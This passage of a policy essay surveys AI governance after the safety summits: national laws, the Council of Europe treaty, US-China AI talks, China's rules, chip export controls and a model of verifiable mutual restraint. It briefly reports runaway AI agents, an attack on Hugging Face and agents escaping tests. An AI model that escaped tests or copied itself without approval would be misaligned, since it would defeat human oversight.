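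But Korean legislators had started work on the act long before the Seoul summit. A subcommittee approved an early version in February 2023, nine months before Bletchley, and the final act merged 19 bills. Legislators passed it less than two weeks after impeaching Yoon Suk Yeol, the president who had hosted the Seoul summit, so they are unlikely to have done it to give him a success. Much of the act promotes the Korean AI industry, which both main parties wanted. The government later set the threshold for the largest models at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure from President Biden's executive order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and after companies asked for time to prepare, the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Domestic politics explains why Korea passed an act, though the summit probably influenced the parts on safety.

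Japan came close to writing American companies' safety pledges into law. In February 2024, a working group of the governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed a law that would require frontier developers to report to the state and would penalize violations. Its list of duties closely followed the White House commitments, including testing by outsiders and protecting model weights. The pledges had reached a Japanese draft law within seven months, without a treaty.

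The government chose a much weaker law. The 2025 act asks companies to cooperate with official AI policy and lets the government investigate harmful uses and give advice, but it sets no fines. Officials worried that Japan was falling behind in AI investment and use, and the government's expert advisers preferred existing laws and voluntary measures. Japan had also led the G7 talks that produced a voluntary code for developers two days before Bletchley. Ministers could cite that code when they argued that a stricter law was unnecessary, though their concern about falling behind would probably have led them to a weaker law anyway.

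The Canadian government introduced a bill for the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In 2023 it launched a voluntary code to cover the period until the act took effect. Wang and colleagues list the code among the voluntary measures on which much of global AI policy depends. Cohere, Canada's best-known AI developer, was an early signatory.

The act was part of a larger privacy bill. Civil society groups complained that the government had barely consulted anyone, and companies complained that the act's terms were vague. A parliamentary committee was still working on the bill when Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament on January 6, 2025, which ended all unfinished bills. Evan Solomon, who became AI minister that May, said the new government would put less emphasis on regulation and would not bring the act back in its old form. The code may have made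 the delay easier to tolerate, but the government's collapse is enough to explain why the act failed. Canada had signed the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul, but neither helped the bill survive.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

Unlike summit declarations, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence would be a legally binding international agreement. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature on September 5, 2024. Britain, the United States and the EU signed that day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. Countries that join must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

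The treaty takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. A year after it opened for signature, more than a dozen countries had signed it and none had ratified it. In a 2026 House of Lords exchange, printed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, Lord Clement-Jones asked when Britain would ratify the treaty, which it had signed nearly two years earlier. He also asked how Britain would keep its promise that "existing laws and measures will be enhanced".

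The clearest link between the treaty and domestic law is in Switzerland. In February 2025 its government decided to ratify the treaty and ordered officials to draft the necessary legal changes, on subjects such as transparency and discrimination, by the end of 2026. The EU had finished its AI Act before it signed the treaty, so the treaty can't have produced that law.

Even after ratification, the treaty would do little to constrain frontier developers. It mainly binds governments in their own use of AI, lets each country choose how to deal with private companies, and exempts national security. Negotiators accepted the flexibility on companies partly to keep the United States involved. A country could therefore be bound by the treaty and still rely on the voluntary commitments it already has.

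### Institutions and shared terms

Counting laws may be an unfair way to judge the summits. Their supporters can argue that governments need experts and a common vocabulary before they can write good rules, and that three years is a short time to build either. The British institute is the best evidence for this view.

At the end of November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read MPs parts of a letter in which the institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it (Lynch and Corbett, in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). He announced a cabinet committee on AI and promised to make safety a priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. According to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, AI had seemed largely peripheral to him when he took office in July. The Department for Work and Pensions had also just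 suffered a cyberattack, which Burnham said had probably involved AI. But he concentrated on the danger of systems that build their own successors, and he would not have learned much about that from the attack alone.

The summits are only partly responsible for that expertise. The institute grew out of a task force that the British government had set up in the spring of 2023, months before the Bletchley summit. The summit raised its profile and encouraged other countries to found similar bodies. Because the promised bill never appeared, the institute's independence still has no basis in law, and it has already lost access to models once.

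The evidence that the summits gave countries shared terms is also mixed. CSIS compared nine bills, codes and proposals and found four duties in all of them: adopting a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. The Seoul commitments contain all four and helped make them normal outside the few companies that invented them. But the nine documents differ on which models and harms the rules should cover, and the most widely copied threshold came from a US executive order rather than a summit. EU, California and New York law still define "serious incident" differently, so the summits have not yet supplied the common definition that an international reporting system would need.

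Burnham now wants governments to agree on a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the compact's proposed guardrails, which include prompt incident reporting by developers and checks by independent experts. Britain's own law does not yet impose these duties on any frontier developer. The AI Security Institute is due to publish draft international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

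## Talks between the United States and China

Britain's proposed compact would achieve little without the United States and China, whose developers train nearly all of the most capable models. Companies have the least power over developers in the other country. Anthropic can publish a safety framework that California then copies into law, but it can't make Alibaba follow one. Only the Chinese government can do that, and Americans would have to influence that government through diplomacy, experts or trade.

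### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. American officials raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on their country's technology. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no further official dialogue for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds this gap remarkable given how fast the technology was moving.

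In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials had been urging China to say this publicly, so the statement was a diplomatic success. It changed little in American policy, because the Defense Department had already adopted the principle in its 2022 nuclear review. It also did not affect what AI developers may build or release.

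President Trump and President Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed on a formal process that included an emergency hotline for AI incidents, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. China's commerce ministry described their session, held during trade talks, as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI at the White House on September 24.

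The governments use different names for the dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), calls it 人工智能对话, an "artificial intelligence dialogue". The White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). But in the Chinese account of their next meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), only Trump uses that term, while Xi still says "artificial intelligence".

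Neither government has published a definition of a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act alone in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks includes this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). In the Chinese account, Xi made a much more general call for AI to stay under human control. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least some minimal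 limits on AI. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*).

It is unclear whether the follow-up exchange took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for November 27, but neither government appears to have announced a result by the start of December. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen might count as an exchange on AI, but the September agreement was for a working meeting between officials.

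None of these talks is known to have changed a rule for AI developers in either country. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said when he agreed to the alert system in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. It may be too soon to expect new rules. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the dialogue should aim for regular contact between technical experts rather than negotiated concessions. Before the September talks, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times predicted only "a handful of toothless risk management clauses".

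Companies influenced the agenda, though unintentionally. Bessent named runaway AI agents as one of the risks he wanted to discuss and blamed OpenAI's management for the attack on Hugging Face. Trump and Xi had agreed to the talks two months before the attack, so it wasn't the reason for them, but it helps explain why the two countries wanted a hotline.

### Where China's rules came from

China had binding rules for AI services before the American companies made their 2023 pledges. Most of these rules originated domestically. The measures with clearer foreign connections are mostly voluntary.

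| Measure | Binding? | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on synthetic media (January 2023) and labelling (September 2025) | Yes | Domestic concern about deepfakes, fraud and rumours |
| Registration and security assessment of public chatbots (August 2023) | Yes | Domestic control of online content |
| Rules on human-like AI services (July 2026) | Yes | Domestic concern about emotional dependence and children |
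| Developers' safety commitments (December 2024) | No | An industry body, with strong similarities to foreign pledges |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (February 2025) | No | Contact with foreign safety institutes |

The labelling rules require visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden markers in the files. China's earlier rules on synthetic media had already required labels on realistic fakes six months before American developers promised, in July 2023, to develop similar marking. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment follows those earlier rules back to Chinese debates about deepfakes. He also found that Tencent, the Chinese company that owns the messaging service WeChat, influenced their wording. Tencent had promoted "deep synthesis" as a more neutral name for deepfakes, and the regulators used it.

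The rules on human-like services cover chatbots that act as friends or partners. In its December 2025 draft, China's internet regulator proposed that providers remind users that they are talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours, and have a person take over if a user threatens suicide. None of the talks with the United States had dealt with these subjects.

Foreign contact has had more influence on how Chinese experts think about extreme risks. Much of it happened in track-two dialogues, where experts from different countries meet without speaking for their governments. At a March 2024 dialogue in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval. That July, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety. Sheehan describes how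 concern spread from scientists like Yao, who had discussed these dangers with foreign colleagues, to policy advisers and then to party documents. This account is plausible, but the party already wanted to control AI for its own reasons, and "safety" in Chinese policy also covers political content.

Brookings and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua University have run a track-two dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and both now recommend more contact between the two governments. As organisers, they have reason to speak well of dialogue, but they also know better than most people what Chinese and American experts can discuss productively, so their stake in it is no reason to dismiss their views.

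The China AI Safety and Development Association is the best example of foreign contact producing an institution. Launched around the Paris summit, it is a network of existing universities and research bodies that presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) that its main purpose was to represent China in international discussions. It gives foreign governments a body to talk to, but it cannot compel Chinese developers to do anything.

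### What Chinese developers promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance, which has close ties to the industry ministry. They promised to:

- set up teams to manage safety risks
- test their models, including with red teams
- protect data and computing infrastructure
- be more open about what their models can do
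- support research on the safety of advanced systems

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment noted the following month that the Chinese promises closely resembled those of Western companies. The Seoul commitments, which Zhipu had signed seven months earlier, are an obvious model. But the Chinese companies did not promise to define an intolerable level of risk or to stop development if they reached it.

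The promises have had little visible effect on Chinese law. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to strengthening AI risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. This provision overlaps with the promises but is far too general to show that it was copied from them. The amendment does not require developers to publish safety frameworks.

Chinese developers also had less to offer legislators than American ones. When California wrote SB 53, leading companies had been publishing safety frameworks for well over a year, and the state had no comparable law. Chinese companies made their promises more than a year after China began requiring security assessments of public chatbots, so they had little hope of preventing regulation. Chinese law concentrated on content, however, and the companies' promises on advanced systems went beyond it, so a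 future statute could still draw on them.

### Nvidia, Trump and the H200

Official talks were more visibly connected to one kind of domestic rule, the American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department introduced these in October 2022. Since then, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has lobbied to loosen them, and the Chinese government has sought the same through diplomacy, which is an unusual combination.

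On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that he had told Xi he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the American government taking 25% of the revenue. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months and built a close relationship with Trump. Trump also wanted stable relations with China after agreeing a trade truce with Xi that autumn.

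Lobbying seems to explain the choice of chip better than diplomacy does. If Xi had bargained hard for the H200, Chinese companies would presumably have bought it in large numbers. Licensing records show that by May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but none had shipped. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips. Xi may still have valued the concession as a sign of goodwill, or Beijing may have decided only later to favour domestic suppliers. Nvidia didn't get everything it wanted either, since its more advanced Blackwell chips stayed off the Chinese market.

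The decision became much harder to defend in late October, when The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a woman close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company accused of helping restricted chips reach China. China called the spying accusations groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe anyone had compromised national security or company secrets. Further reporting found that some approved H200 buyers had links to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of the Chinese military.

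On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. It requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Trump had reportedly put off tougher limits, and he told reporters he didn't want to "insult China just before you get there". Diplomacy may therefore have weakened or delayed the controls, but it didn't prevent them.

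China also has leverage. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that the country's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures, and that China's suspension of a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire at the end of November. The electronics industry uses all three materials. Regardless of what Nvidia tells him, a president who wants those exports to continue has a reason to be lenient on chip export controls.

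Congress is less exposed to this bargaining. Members of both parties want to put chip restrictions in the annual defence bill, and Lau and colleagues report that both parties' House leaders support the idea. The latest version of one proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Nvidia or Xi would find it much harder to undo a statute by persuading one man. Congress had not passed the restrictions by December 1, and Huang was due to testify that week.

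American chip controls aim to slow China's AI developers, but they don't require any developer, Chinese or American, to make its models safer. They also complicate the safety talks, because China wants access to the chips and brought up the restrictions at the first meeting, in Geneva. Xi may see little reason to slow China's developers voluntarily while the United States is using chip controls against them.

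### The fear of losing the race

American companies and officials often cite competition as a reason not to restrain AI. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly because it might fall behind less careful rivals, and Trump cancelled the first signing of his June order because he wanted to protect America's lead over China. No company framework or state law can fully resolve that concern. When AI company staff and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in 2026 for slower AI development, they couldn't promise that Chinese developers would slow down too.

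Governments can make their restraint depend on each other's. That is the best argument for putting diplomacy first, and a simple model makes it clearer. Suppose mutual restraint is worth *S* to a government, compared with a race in which nobody holds back. Racing while the other side keeps its promise is worth *g*, and keeping the promise while the other side races costs *ℓ*. If the government thinks the other side will keep its word with probability *q*, restraint is the better choice when

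$$qS-(1-q)\ell > qg$$

and, provided that *S* is greater than *g*, this means

$$q>\frac{\ell}{S+\ell-g}$$

With invented values of 10 for *S*, 6 for *g* and 12 for *ℓ*, the government needs to be more than 75% sure that its rival will show restraint. Few American or Chinese officials would be that sure of the other country. If racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, the government has reason to race even when it is certain that its rival will hold back.

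A signed agreement might raise *q* a little, but good monitoring would reduce both the cheater's gain, *g*, and the honest side's loss, *ℓ*, because each side could detect cheating within weeks and then resume its own work. With *g* at 2 and *ℓ* at 3, the required confidence falls to about 27%. Governments have to make the bargain, as the case for diplomacy holds, but the bargain depends on monitoring methods that a summit can't create by declaration.

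Yonadav Shavit proposed one such method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would compare the two on a random sample of chips. If a secret run used 1% of a country's registered chips, inspecting 300 of them would include at least one from that run about 95% of the time:

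$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 0.95$$

The snapshots would also have to be intact, and inspectors would have to know where the chips were. Otherwise, a developer could run its secret project on chips missing from the register. The Megaspeed allegations suggest that chips are hard to track, even for a government that controls their export.

Company practice could help with this. Nvidia recently announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills under discussion for the defence package, would make such checks a legal requirement. Nvidia acted while Congress was threatening stricter controls, so its new practice is partly a response to the bills. But China may not accept American tracking technology. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in chips sold there. Treaty monitoring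 would need hardware that both governments could inspect.

Governments would also have to agree on what to test. Bessent expects the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, and in the United States developers have produced much of that knowledge. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. American negotiators could offer China very few such requirements from their own law. Federal review before release is officially voluntary, whereas China already requires security assessments for public chatbots, though mostly to control content. When the Montreal Protocol was negotiated, by contrast, the United States could already restrict CFCs under its own law.

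The incident channel has the same weakness. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. No general federal law requires an American developer to tell the federal government that its agents have escaped a test, and California's emergency office said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's reporting threshold. If a similar attack happened, federal officials might have nothing to send through the channel until the victim disclosed it publicly, when Chinese officials could also learn of it from the news.
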